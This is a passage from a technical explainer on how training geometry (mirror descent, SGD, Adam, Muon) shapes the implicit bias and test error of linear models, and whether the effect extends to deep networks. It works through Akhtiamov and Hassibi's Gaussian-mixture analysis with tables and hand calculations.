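# Does the effect of training geometry on generalisation, shown for linear models, hold for deep neural networks?

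## The question and the ideas it rests on

A neural network learns when an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs match a set of training examples. Most optimisers compute the gradient of a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the examples, and use it to change the weights in a way that lowers the loss. Optimisers differ in how they measure the size of a change to the weights, and this measure is their training geometry. Researchers have proved that, for simple linear models, the geometry affects which model training produces and how many mistakes that model makes on new data. It is still an open question whether the same holds for deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern AI.

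### Why the optimiser matters at all

A linear model with two weights multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results, giving a score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the training set holds a single example, the input (1/2, 3/2) with target 1, the model fits it perfectly when w₁/2 + 3w₂/2 = 1. A whole line of weight settings satisfies this equation, including (2, 0), (0, 2/3) and (−1, 1). A model with more weights than training examples, as modern networks usually have, is called overparameterised. It generally has infinitely many interpolating solutions, which are weight settings that fit every training example.

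All interpolating solutions have zero training loss, so the loss does not distinguish between them. Their predictions on new inputs differ. For example, the weights (2, 0) give the input (−2, 1) a score of −4, while the weights (0, 2/3) give it 2/3. If the sign of the score decides the class, the two models put this input in opposite classes. The generalisation error, or test error, is the probability that a trained model misclassifies a new example from the same distribution as the training data. It can vary widely among models that fit the training data equally well.

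The starting weights and the optimiser determine which solution training reaches, because the loss does not. Implicit bias is an optimiser's tendency to reach one kind of interpolating solution rather than another, with no penalty added to the loss. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) asked whether the geometry alone can predict this tendency, regardless of incidental settings such as the step size. For linear models it often can, and the clearest case is a family of optimisers called mirror descent.

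### Mirror descent

Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights: w_new = w_old − η∇L(w_old), where L is the loss and η the step size. Mirror descent makes the same subtraction on a transformed copy of the weights:

∇ψ(w_new) = ∇ψ(w_old) − η∇L(w_old)

The function ψ, called the potential, must be strictly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with no flat stretches, so that the transformation ∇ψ is reversible. Each step transforms the weights, subtracts the gradient and transforms back. Stochastic mirror descent (SMD) does this with a gradient computed from one example or a small batch.

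When the potential is half the squared Euclidean norm, ψ(w) = ½(w₁² + w₂² + …), its gradient ∇ψ(w) is w. The transformation then leaves w unchanged, so the formula becomes gradient descent, and its stochastic form becomes stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Other potentials give other optimisers. A common choice is ψ(w) = (|w₁|^p + |w₂|^p + …)/p, the p-th power of the ℓp norm divided by p, which turns each weight wᵢ into |wᵢ|^(p−1) with its sign kept. Sun, Ahn and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Mirror Descent Maximizes Generalized Margin and Can Be Implemented Efficiently* that this transformation adds almost no computation to training because it handles each weight separately. They also noted that p cannot be exactly 1, because the ℓ1 norm is not strictly convex. "ℓ1 mirror descent" is therefore always an approximation, for instance with p = 1.1.

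The effect of p is easiest to see with very small steps. Mirror descent then behaves like gradient descent with each weight's gradient divided by the curvature of the potential at that weight, which here is (p−1)|w|^(p−2). When p is below 2, the curvature is large near zero, so small weights hardly move while large ones move fast, and the model ends up relying mostly on a few weights. When p is above 2, the small weights move fastest and catch up. Hyperbolic entropy (hypentropy) is a potential that behaves like the ℓ1 norm for large weights and so also favours sparse solutions, those with few weights far from zero. Pesme, Dragomir and Flammarion (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow on Separable Data*, note that it also arises naturally in analyses of ordinary gradient descent on certain simple networks.

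A potential also defines a measure of distance between two weight settings, the Bregman divergence:

D(w, w′) = ψ(w) − ψ(w′) − ∇ψ(w′)·(w − w′)

This is the gap between the potential at w and the value at w of the tangent drawn at w′. It is never negative, and it is zero only when w and w′ are equal. For the potential of gradient descent, it equals ½‖w − w′‖², half the squared Euclidean distance. Each mirror descent step balances lowering the loss against staying close to the current weights, with closeness measured by D.

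### Two facts about linear models

The first known result is for losses that reach their minimum at a finite score, such as the squared error. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that if mirror descent brings such a loss to zero on a linear model, it converges to the interpolating solution closest to the starting weights in Bregman divergence. If training starts at the minimum of the potential (zero, for the norms above), this is the interpolating solution with the smallest potential.

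The proof uses the fact that, in a linear model, the gradient from any example is a multiple of that example's input. Every step therefore changes the transformed weights ∇ψ(w) by a combination of training inputs, whatever the step size. At the end of training, the weights fit all the examples, and ∇ψ(w) differs from its starting value by a combination of the inputs. These are exactly the conditions for minimising the Bregman divergence among interpolating solutions, and strict convexity ensures that only one solution meets them. The argument also holds for small batches, and for momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) if it acts on the transformed weights. Momentum on the original weights can change the end point. *Implicit Bias and Convergence of Matrix Stochastic Mirror Descent* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee from weight vectors to weight matrices.

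Classifiers are usually trained on a different loss, such as the logistic loss. For an example x with label y of +1 or −1, this loss is log(1 + e^(−y w·x)), which approaches zero as y w·x grows but never reaches it. If some weights classify every training example correctly, doubling them lowers the loss further, so training makes the weights grow without limit and they never settle on final values. The predicted class depends only on the sign of w·x, which the length of w doesn't affect, so it is more useful to study the direction that w approaches.

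The answer involves the margin, which is the smallest score by which a classifier gets a training example right after its weights are scaled to unit size in a chosen norm. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest margin in the Euclidean norm, the solution that a classical support vector machine computes. Sun, Ahn and colleagues proved that mirror descent with an ℓp potential approaches the maximum-margin direction in the potential's own norm. Sun, Gatmiry and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent*, extended this result to all smooth potentials that scale by a fixed power when the weights scale. Pesme and colleagues then covered many potentials without this scaling property, including hypentropy, for mirror flow, the limit of mirror descent with infinitely small steps.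 For those potentials, the direction depends on the potential's shape far from zero, where the weights end up.

As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss, and eventually the gradient comes only from them. The transformed weights then align with a combination of those inputs, which is the condition for a maximum margin. The starting weights don't affect this outcome because they become negligible as the weights grow, though they do affect the solution reached with squared loss.

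Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is slow, however. For gradient descent with a fixed step size, the bound that Sun and colleagues gave in 2023 shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Normalising the steps can speed up convergence considerably. Even so, the maximum-margin direction is where very long training leads, and a run that stops early may be some way from it.

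### One training point, three classifiers

The same 2023 paper illustrates the effect with the training point used above, (1/2, 3/2), now with the label +1. Every gradient is a multiple of (1/2, 3/2), so the transformed weights, which start at zero, stay in the ratio 1 to 3. Undoing the transformation gives w₂/w₁ = 3^(1/(p−1)). This ratio is 3 for p = 2, about 1.13 for p = 10, and 59,049 for p = 1.1, which puts almost all the weight on the second coordinate. In this example, squared loss and logistic loss lead to the same direction.

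The table shows each solution scaled so that the training point scores exactly 1, along with the labels the three classifiers give to two new points.

| Norm | Weights | Label for (−2, 1) | Label for (2, −1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (limit as p approaches 1) | (0, 0.667) | +1 | −1 |
| ℓ2 (gradient descent) | (0.2, 0.6) | +1 | +1 |
| ℓ10 | (0.456, 0.515) | −1 | +1 |

The ℓ1 solution ignores the first coordinate. The ℓ2 solution points at the training point, and its decision boundary is perpendicular to that direction. The ℓ10 solution weights the coordinates almost equally, since the ℓ10 norm is close to the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the largest weight. All three classify the training point correctly, and the training data gives no reason to prefer one of them. If only the second coordinate carried information about the class, the ℓ1 classifier would be the best choice.

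### From mirror descent to Adam and Muon

Few practitioners train networks with mirror descent under that name. The optimisers they use often resemble a different family, steepest descent, in which each step lowers the loss the most, to first order, among all steps of a given size in a chosen norm. The Euclidean norm again gives gradient descent. The ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient in absolute value. The ℓ∞ norm gives sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

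In steepest descent, the measure of a step depends only on the step itself, whereas the Bregman divergence in mirror descent generally also depends on the current weights. This difference matters with squared loss. Gunasekar and colleagues ran steepest descent in the ℓ4/3 norm on two training examples with three weights and found that the end point depended on the step size. Even infinitely small steps did not lead to the solution closest to the start in that norm.

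For linear classification with separable data (data that some linear classifier labels perfectly), the difference disappears in the long run. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent in any norm, with small enough steps, reaches the maximum margin in that norm under the exponential loss, a close relative of the logistic loss. Sun and colleagues observed in 2023 that mirror descent has the same bias when its potential is a power of that norm. The training point above shows the agreement. Starting from zero, coordinate descent moves along (0, 1), gradient descent along (1, 3), and sign descent along (1, 1), which is close to the ℓ10 solution.

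This link applies to two widely used optimisers, Adam and Muon. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Without the averaging, that ratio is the gradient's sign. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam with the averaging reaches the maximum ℓ∞ margin. Their analysis left out the small constant that implementations add to the denominator for stability. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, extended the result to more than two classes. They also treated spectral descent, which is steepest descent in the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Spectral descent sets all the non-zero singular values of the gradient matrix to one, and it approaches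 the maximum margin in the spectral norm. It is the core of Muon, which has drawn much attention for training large language models. Choosing between SGD, Adam and Muon is therefore in effect choosing a geometry, so experiments that compare them on deep networks are evidence on whether geometry shapes what those networks learn.

The match is exact only for idealised versions. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) found that Adam with a small positive stability constant first comes close to the maximum ℓ∞ margin and only much later turns towards the Euclidean one. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows with constructed datasets that processing one example at a time can also change the solution Adam converges to. In practice, Muon uses a fixed number of approximation steps and its own stability constant. *From Spectral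 to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proved that on linear problems this version converges to the maximum Euclidean margin. An accuracy gap between Adam and SGD is therefore weaker evidence about ℓ∞ geometry than it may seem.

### What it would mean for the result to carry over

The conjecture about deep networks comes from Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2023), in *The Generalization Error of Stochastic Mirror Descent on Over-Parametrized Linear Models*. They calculated the test error of SMD on a Gaussian mixture, a data model in which the points in each class are normally distributed around that class's mean. They found that which potential gave the lower error depended on how the two means differed, and wrote, "We believe this general principle to hold for deep networks as well". They did not attempt a proof, which they said would need a much harder analysis.

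The proof for linear models does not extend directly to deep networks. In a deep network, an example's gradient is no longer a fixed multiple of its input, because it changes as the weights change. The transformed weights can then stop being a combination of the training inputs, the property that determined the solution in the linear case. Some theory exists for homogeneous networks, whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all the weights are multiplied by c. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers mirror flow in such networks, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers steepest descent with momentum. Margin theorems for these networks typically establish convergence to a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin but need not have the largest one. Further argument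 is needed to get from these theorems to conclusions about test error.

It also matters what "this general principle" covers. It can mean any of three claims:

1. Optimisers with different geometries reach different test errors on the same data.
2. Which optimiser wins depends on how well its geometry matches the data, so the ranking can reverse from one dataset to another.
3. A formula gives the test error from the potential and the data distribution.

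Akhtiamov and Hassibi established all three claims for their Gaussian mixtures, but in deep networks some could hold without the others. One careful experiment could show that test errors differ between potentials. If the same potential gave the lowest error on every dataset, the choice of optimiser would matter but its match with the data would not. The formula needs a theorem, which accuracy measurements cannot replace. The sentence just before the quotation describes performance as depending on both the mirror and the data model, so the quotation is most naturally read as making the first two claims. The third claim goes beyond what the authors said they believed.

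Researchers hold three broad views. The first is that a deep network's test error varies with the mirror much as a linear model's does. The second is that the effect depends on the training regime. It can be strong under feature learning, when the hidden units change substantially and come to respond to structure in the data, and it can vanish in very wide networks in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move from their starting values. The third is that architecture and data matter more than the optimiser.

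## The linear result: test error on two Gaussian classes depends on the mirror

The conjecture about deep networks came from a calculation for linear models that Akhtiamov and Hassibi published in February 2023. Their main theorem covers any mirror (another word for the potential). They applied it to two kinds of data, and the better of two optimisers on one kind was the worse on the other.

### The classification problem

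Each example is a vector x of d numbers. Vectors in class 1 have the label +1 and follow a normal distribution with mean μ1 and covariance matrix Σ1, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. Vectors in class 2 have the label −1 and follow a normal distribution with mean μ2 and covariance matrix Σ2. The training set has n examples, half from each class. Since n is smaller than d, the model is overparameterised. The theory describes the limit in which both n and d go to infinity.

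The classifier is a weight vector w with d entries. It assigns x to class 1 when the score wᵀx (the dot product w·x) is positive and to class 2 when the score is negative. The classifier has no separate threshold, so its decision boundary passes through the origin.

Training treats the labels as target numbers, with a loss that reaches zero only when every training score equals its label exactly, and it starts at the minimum of the potential ψ. If X is the matrix whose columns are the training inputs and y is the vector of labels, SMD therefore solves

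minimise ψ(w) subject to Xᵀw = y.

Akhtiamov and Hassibi compared SGD, where ψ is the squared Euclidean norm, with an optimiser they called ℓ1-SMD, where ψ is the ℓ1 norm.

### From weights to test error

Suppose training has produced some w. A new example from class 1 equals μ1 plus normally distributed noise with covariance Σ1. Its score is therefore μ1ᵀw plus a single normally distributed number with mean zero and variance wᵀΣ1w. The classifier gets the example wrong when that number is below −μ1ᵀw. Write Q(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, so that Q(0) = 0.5, Q(1) ≈ 0.159 and Q(2) ≈ 0.023. Dividing by the standard deviation gives an error probability of Q(μ1ᵀw/√(wᵀΣ1w)) for class 1. The same argument works for class 2 with the sign reversed. If new examples come from either class with equal probability, the test error is

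E(w) = ½Q(μ1ᵀw/√(wᵀΣ1w)) + ½Q(−μ2ᵀw/√(wᵀΣ2w)).

This formula depends on the weight vector w through only four numbers, even if w has thousands of entries. When the noise is isotropic (equally strong in all directions), with Σ1 = σ1²I and Σ2 = σ2²I, the four reduce to three: the average scores of the two classes, μ1ᵀw and μ2ᵀw, and the squared length ‖w‖². Two optimisers could then produce very different weights and still have the same test error if these three numbers agreed.

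The formula also gives a benchmark. *Regularized Linear Regression for Binary Classification* (Akhtiamov, Ghane and Hassibi, 2023) showed that when both classes have noise of the same strength σ and their means are equally long, the best linear classifier is w = μ1 − μ2. Its error is Q(‖μ1 − μ2‖/2σ), which depends only on the distance between the means relative to the noise. No training algorithm can find this classifier reliably when n is smaller than d, because there are too few examples to estimate the means well.

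### Replacing a random matrix with two random vectors

It is harder to find the three numbers for the weights that training produces. Those weights depend on the whole random matrix X, through a minimisation that usually has no closed-form solution. Akhtiamov and Hassibi used the Convex Gaussian Min-Max Theorem (CGMT), which replaces this minimisation with a simpler problem that has nearly the same answer.

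The theorem starts from a primary problem of the form

minimise over w, maximise over u: uᵀGw + f(w, u),

where G is an n × d matrix of independent standard normal numbers and f is a function without any of the randomness in G. To bring the interpolation problem into this form, one introduces a multiplier for each training example, collects the multipliers in a vector u, and looks for the minimum over w of the maximum over u of ψ(w) + uᵀ(Xᵀw − y). If any training score misses its label, the maximisation over u makes the expression infinite, so only interpolating solutions remain. Each training input is its class mean plus noise. The noise supplies the term uᵀGw, once the noise levels σ1 and σ2 have been absorbed into the multipliers. The potential, the means and the labels all go into f.

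The auxiliary problem keeps f and changes only the random term:

minimise over w, maximise over u: ‖u‖ gᵀw + ‖w‖ hᵀu + f(w, u).

Here g is a vector of d standard normal numbers and h is a vector of n. With n = 100 and d = 1000, the primary problem contains 100,000 random numbers and the auxiliary problem contains 1,100. In the auxiliary problem, the vectors w and u interact only through their lengths instead of through a matrix.

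It isn't obvious that the two problems should have anything to do with each other. For fixed w and u, both random terms are normal with mean zero, but the variance is ‖w‖²‖u‖² in the primary problem and twice that in the auxiliary one. In the 1980s the mathematician Yehoram Gordon added a term γ‖w‖‖u‖ to the primary problem, with γ one more standard normal number, which makes the variances equal. He then compared how strongly the values at different pairs (w, u) correlate in the two problems. From this he proved that the optimal value of the modified primary problem is no more likely than that of the auxiliary problem to fall below any given level. One can remove the extra term at the cost of a factor of two, because γ is negative half the time and the term then only lowers the value. If Φ is the optimal value of the primary problem and φ that of the auxiliary problem, the result is

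P(Φ < c) ≤ 2P(φ ≤ c) for every c.

This bound rules out values of Φ far below φ, but Φ could still be far above φ. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, added an upper bound for problems in which f is convex in w and concave in u and both vectors range over convex sets. In these problems, swapping the minimum and the maximum doesn't change the value. Swapping them and flipping the sign gives another problem of the same type, and applying Gordon's bound to that problem bounds Φ from above. So if φ is almost always close to some number, Φ is close to the same number. The interpolation problem meets the convexity conditions because ψ is convex and everything else in f is linear in w and in u.

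The error formula needs properties of the solution, so it is not enough to know that the two problems have equal optimal values. *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* (2016), which contains the version of the theorem that Akhtiamov and Hassibi cite, explains how to get these properties from the optimal values. Suppose the solution of the auxiliary problem has a squared length close to 0.08. One then solves the auxiliary problem again, using only weight vectors whose squared length differs from 0.08 by more than a small tolerance. If this restriction raises the optimal value by a definite amount, the comparison between the problems implies that it raises the primary value too. The primary solution must then also have a squared length close to 0.08, with a probability that approaches one as the dimensions grow. The same argument gives μ1ᵀw and μ2ᵀw, the remaining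 numbers in the error formula.

### The theorem for a general mirror

In the auxiliary problem, the maximisation over u is easy. One splits u into a length α and a direction, and the best direction can be read off at once. After dropping terms that become negligible for large n, Akhtiamov and Hassibi arrived at a problem in which α multiplies a single bracket. Because α can be arbitrarily large, that bracket cannot be positive at the solution, so it acts as a constraint. For σ1 = σ2 = 1 the problem becomes

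minimise ψ(w) subject to √n · √(‖w‖² + ½(μ1ᵀw − 1)² + ½(μ2ᵀw + 1)²) ≤ −gᵀw.

The expression under the second root is the mean squared difference between score and label on new examples. On the training examples, that difference has to be zero. The term −gᵀw measures how much the weights have fit the noise in the training set. A weight vector can therefore interpolate only if it fits enough training noise to offset its errors on new examples. This constraint is the same for every optimiser, and the mirror determines which solution training reaches.

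Their main theorem states the result for any ψ and any noise levels σ1 and σ2. The weights that SMD finds have the same distribution of values, and the same μ1ᵀw, μ2ᵀw and ‖w‖², as the w that solves

max over α ≥ 0, min over w and β ≥ 0, max over γ1, γ2 of

ψ(w) + α gᵀw + α/(2β) + (αβn/2)‖w‖² + γ1(μ1ᵀw − 1)/σ1 + γ2(μ2ᵀw + 1)/σ2 − (γ1² + γ2²)/(αβn).

The additional variables make the expression easier to minimise over w. β removes the outer square root through the identity √x = min over β > 0 of 1/(2β) + βx/2, and γ1 and γ2 similarly remove the squares from the terms that contain the class means. w then appears only in ψ(w), in ‖w‖² and in linear terms. If ψ is a sum over the individual weights, as the ℓ1 norm and the squared ℓ2 norm are, the minimisation over d weights splits into d one-variable problems, which leaves only a few scalars to find.

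The theorem describes the limit of infinite n and d, but Akhtiamov and Hassibi wrote that n above 100 is enough in practice. Thrampoulidis and colleagues had reported good agreement for related problems at dimensions of a few hundred. The 2023 proof is somewhat informal. The CGMT requires w and u to range over bounded sets, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues noted that problems without such bounds first need a proof that the solutions stay bounded. The 2023 proof omits this step. The comparison with simulations below therefore helps check both the argument and how quickly the results approach the limit as n and d grow.

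### What the theorem gives for ℓ2 and ℓ1

For SGD, each one-variable problem is quadratic, and the solution is

wᵢ = −(αgᵢ + γ1μ1ᵢ/σ1 + γ2μ2ᵢ/σ2)/(2 + αβn).

The whole weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of the two class means and the random vector g. The means contribute signal, and g represents the noise that the classifier has memorised. The coefficients γ1 and γ2 have explicit formulas in terms of α and β, so only α and β have to be found numerically.

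For ℓ1-SMD, the same combination appears inside a different function. Let tᵢ = αgᵢ + γ1μ1ᵢ/σ1 + γ2μ2ᵢ/σ2. Then

wᵢ = −sign(tᵢ) · max(0, |tᵢ| − 1)/(αβn).

Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding. It moves tᵢ towards zero by 1, or sets it to zero if tᵢ is between −1 and 1. Coordinates where signal and noise combine weakly therefore get no weight, while those where the combination is strong keep most of their weight. This case has four scalars to find, or three when the two classes are symmetric, because γ2 then equals −γ1.

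### Two models with opposite winners

To compare the optimisers, Akhtiamov and Hassibi chose two versions of the Gaussian mixture, both with noise of variance 1 in every direction.

In Model 1, the entries of μ1 are independent standard normal numbers, and μ2 = √(1 − ε²) μ1 + εv, where v is another vector of the same kind and ε = 0.1. Both means have length about √d, and the angle between them is less than 6 degrees. The difference between the classes is small in each coordinate and spread evenly over all d coordinates.

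In Model 2, the two class means differ only in the first coordinate, which is +2 for class 1 and −2 for class 2. The other coordinates are drawn from a standard normal distribution and are the same in both means, so they contain no information about the class.

Akhtiamov and Hassibi predicted the test errors by solving the scalar problems with grid search. They then trained linear models with SGD and ℓ1-SMD, starting from weights near zero, and measured the test errors. For Model 2, the ℓ1 results varied more from one draw of the means to another, so they averaged the ℓ1 predictions and measurements over five evaluations each.

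| Model | n | d | ℓ1 predicted | ℓ1 measured | SGD predicted | SGD measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1000 | 0.242 | 0.275 | 0.202 | 0.191 |
| 1 | 200 | 1000 | 0.315 | 0.306 | 0.199 | 0.194 |
| 1 | 100 | 1000 | 0.370 | 0.346 | 0.253 | 0.249 |
| 1 | 1000 | 10000 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 1000 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.155 | 0.152 |
| 2 | 1000 | 10000 | 0.045 | 0.051 | 0.152 | 0.150 |
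| 2 | 500 | 10000 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.211 | 0.218 |

SGD has the lower error in every row of Model 1 and ℓ1-SMD has the lower error in every row of Model 2, in both the predictions and the measurements. The effect is also large. With 100 examples and 1000 weights, switching from ℓ1-SMD to SGD lowers the measured error in Model 1 from 0.346 to 0.249 and raises it in Model 2 from 0.059 to 0.152. Akhtiamov and Hassibi described the advantage of SGD in Model 1 as slight and that of ℓ1-SMD in Model 2 as significant. At this size the two gaps are nearly equal, at 9.7 and 9.3 percentage points, but the ratio between the errors is much larger in Model 2.

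The theory predicts test error more accurately for SGD than for ℓ1-SMD. The largest discrepancy between prediction and measurement is 0.011 for SGD and 0.033 for ℓ1-SMD, both in Model 1 with n = 500. Akhtiamov and Hassibi offered two explanations. First, the ℓ1 prediction requires a search over three scalars instead of two and is more sensitive to small changes in them. Second, ℓ1-SMD takes more iterations to converge, so longer runs might have brought the measured errors closer to the predictions. The ℓ1 prediction also uses the exact ℓ1 norm, which mirror descent can only approximate.

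These discrepancies are too small to change the ranking, but they limit finer comparisons. In Model 2 with d = 10000, halving the number of examples from 1000 to 500 raises the predicted ℓ1 error from 0.045 to 0.048, while the measured error falls from 0.051 to 0.034. One can't conclude from these numbers that ℓ1-SMD does better with less data. The SGD error rises much more clearly, from about 0.15 to above 0.21 in both columns.

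### Checking the numbers by hand

The best classifier for Model 2 gives weight only to the first coordinate. With w = (1, 0, …, 0), the average scores of the two classes are +2 and −2 and the length of w is 1, so the error is Q(2), or about 0.023. The general benchmark gives the same error, since half the distance between the means is 2. With 100 examples and 1000 weights, ℓ1-SMD's measured error is 0.059, about 0.036 above this minimum, and SGD's is 0.152, about 0.129 above it.

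By the same reasoning, if the shared coordinates add nothing to the average scores, the error in Model 2 is Q(2w₁/‖w‖). SGD's error of 0.152 then corresponds to w₁/‖w‖ ≈ 0.51, and ℓ1-SMD's error of 0.059 to w₁/‖w‖ ≈ 0.78. The informative first coordinate therefore makes up about a quarter of SGD's squared length and about three fifths of ℓ1-SMD's. The rest is noise that the classifier picked up while fitting the training labels. The two differ because ℓ1-SMD applies a soft threshold. In Model 2, by symmetry, tᵢ = αgᵢ for every coordinate after the first, and the threshold sets most of these pure-noise terms to zero, while SGD only shrinks them all by the same factor.

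For SGD one can go further and get the predicted error without a grid search. Let D be half the distance between the means. By symmetry, the SGD solution consists of a component of size b along the direction μ1 − μ2 and a component of size a along −g, whose length is about √d. The average scores are then bD and −bD, and the constraint from the auxiliary problem becomes

a√d ≥ √n · √(a² + b² + (bD − 1)²).

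The smallest a² + b² that satisfies this has b = nD/(d + nD²) and a² + b² = nd/((d − n)(d + nD²)). Since the error is Q(bD/√(a² + b²)), the result is

E ≈ Q(D² · √(n(d − n)/(d(d + nD²)))).

In Model 2, D is 2. For n = 100 and d = 1000, b is 200/1400, or about 0.143, and the squared length is about 0.079. The error is Q(1.014) ≈ 0.155, which agrees with the prediction in the table. For n = 500 and d = 10000, the formula gives 0.213, between the predicted 0.211 and the measured 0.218.

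The formula also explains why, in Model 1 at d = 1000, SGD does about as well with 200 examples as with 500. D² is about 2.5 here, and the formula gives errors of 0.251, 0.207 and 0.202 for n = 100, 200 and 500. More examples lower the error by improving the estimate of the difference between the means. But as n approaches d there are fewer spare dimensions, so fitting every label exactly takes a longer weight vector, which amplifies the noise in new examples. Beyond a certain point, this amplified noise cancels the gain from the better estimate.

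SGD has the lowest test error in Model 1, but at d = 1000 its measured errors, between 0.19 and 0.25, are well above the best possible error of Q(√2.5), or about 0.057. At d = 10000 the means are about 10 apart, and the best possible error is below one in a million. The formula gives an error of about 3 in 100,000 for SGD, which explains the zeros in the table. ℓ1-SMD misclassifies about 1 example in 100 even on this easy problem.

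### The limits of the result

Akhtiamov and Hassibi designed each model to suit one of the two optimisers. This proves that the ranking can reverse, but doesn't show how often it would on data that wasn't constructed for the purpose.

The training loss also differs from the one most classifiers use. The analysis assumes that training brings every score to exactly +1 or −1, whereas the logistic loss and its many-class version, the cross-entropy, lead to maximum-margin solutions. *The Performance Analysis of Generalized Margin Maximizer (GMM) on Separable Data* (2020) applies the CGMT to maximum-margin problems. But the two tables compare solutions that fit the labels exactly, and the numbers may differ for margin maximisers.

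The error formula allows any covariance matrices, but the main theorem and both models assume isotropic noise. If the two classes share a covariance matrix, a change of variables returns the problem to the standard form. If their covariance matrices differ in shape, the noise can't be written as a single matrix with identically distributed rows, so the standard convex Gaussian min-max theorem (CGMT) doesn't apply. *A Novel Gaussian Min-Max Theorem and its Applications* (Akhtiamov, Ghane and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general theorem for this case. It tests the theorem on classifiers with an explicit ℓ2 penalty, and the predictions closely match the simulations.

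The main theorem covers every convex mirror in principle, but Akhtiamov and Hassibi worked out only ℓ1 and ℓ2, and called ℓ∞ the most important remaining case. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest weight, so the problem does not separate into one-variable problems in the same way. In their November 2023 paper, Akhtiamov and colleagues derived error formulas for ℓ∞ and found that under a strong penalty the best weights cluster around two values of opposite sign. They added the penalty explicitly to the loss and assumed that some training labels were wrong, so the solutions do not in general interpolate the data. The result is therefore not about implicit bias, although the mathematics is closely related.

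The 2023 result covers only two classes. *One-Bit Quantization and Sparsification for Multiclass Linear Classification with Strong Regularization* (2024) treats any number of classes, again with a strong explicit penalty.

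## Why different data favour different optimisers in linear models

In the Gaussian-mixture tests, ℓ1-SMD had the lower error when a single coordinate separated the classes, and SGD had the lower error when every coordinate contributed a little. A single angle explains both results. Suppose the two classes have isotropic noise of strength σ and the midpoint between their means adds nothing to the score. The test error is then

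E = Q(cos θ · ‖μ1 − μ2‖/2σ),

where θ is the angle between the weight vector and the difference between the class means. The optimiser has no influence on the means or the noise, so it can change the error only through θ. In the Model 2 example worked through above, θ is about 39 degrees for ℓ1-SMD and 59 degrees for SGD.

An optimiser does well when its geometry leads to weights that point along the direction separating the classes. Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues (2020) argued early on, in *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization*, that an optimiser's norm has to be judged against the geometry of the data. In the most detailed recent analysis, *From Geometry to Generalization*, Kim, Song and Yun (2026) ranked idealised versions of Adam, Muon and a newer method by test accuracy.

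### Many classes, three geometries

Kim and colleagues studied a linear classifier for k classes. Its weight matrix W has one row wᵢ for each class, and it assigns an input x to the class with the highest score wᵢ·x. Each class mean μᵢ is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. Training and test examples are class means plus isotropic noise, which has strength r in the test examples. The number of classes and the dimension grow together at a fixed ratio k/d. Training minimises the cross-entropy over the full dataset.

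In high dimensions these means are long and nearly perpendicular to one another, so the classes are easy to separate. Many classifiers label all the training data correctly, even if the examples outnumber the weights. In that case the model is not overparameterised in the usual sense, but the optimiser still determines which of these classifiers training produces.

The newer method is row-normalised gradient descent, which scales each row of the gradient matrix to length one so that every class gets an update of the same size. It is steepest descent in the row norm, the length of the longest row of W. Several recent optimisers for language models include this step. Theorem 3.1 shows that, for every sufficiently large d, row-normalised descent has strictly higher test accuracy in the long run than Adam, sign descent, Muon and spectral descent, with probability at least 1 − e^(−√d) over the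 training data. The theorem assumes that Adam has no stability constant, that Muon computes its singular values exactly, and that the step sizes shrink towards zero. It does not cover ordinary gradient descent. With mini-batches, row-normalised descent still has higher test accuracy than Muon and sign descent if momentum is high enough.

Proposition 3.2 identifies the classifiers behind this ranking. Each optimiser approaches a maximum margin in its own norm. Because the means are nearly perpendicular, maximising the margin is roughly the same as maximising the sum of all the wᵢ·μᵢ with the norm of W at most 1.

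The row norm limits the length of each row separately, and a vector of fixed length has the largest inner product with μᵢ when it points along μᵢ. Row-normalised descent therefore keeps the direction of every class mean.

Adam's norm limits the size of each entry instead. The best choice is to set every entry to its limit, with the sign of the corresponding entry of μᵢ, so a mean of (3, 0.1, −1) gives (1, 1, −1). The cosine of the angle between μᵢ and its sign vector is the sum of the absolute entries of μᵢ divided by √d‖μᵢ‖. The entries of μᵢ are standard normal, so their average absolute value is close to √(2/π) and ‖μᵢ‖ is close to √d. The cosine is therefore close to √(2/π), which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

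Muon's norm limits the singular values of W. The matrix of class means, with their average subtracted, is a sum of perpendicular patterns whose strengths are the matrix's singular values. Muon keeps these patterns but makes their strengths equal. This also turns the rows of W away from the class means, but by less when there are many classes per dimension (k/d), because the strengths are then already more alike. The rows turn by an average of about 21 degrees when k/d = 2 and about 17 degrees when k/d = 3.

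### How an angle becomes an exponential gap

Consider a test example from class i and a rival class j. As in the two-class case, the classifier prefers the wrong class with probability Q(t), where

t = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·μᵢ / (r‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖).

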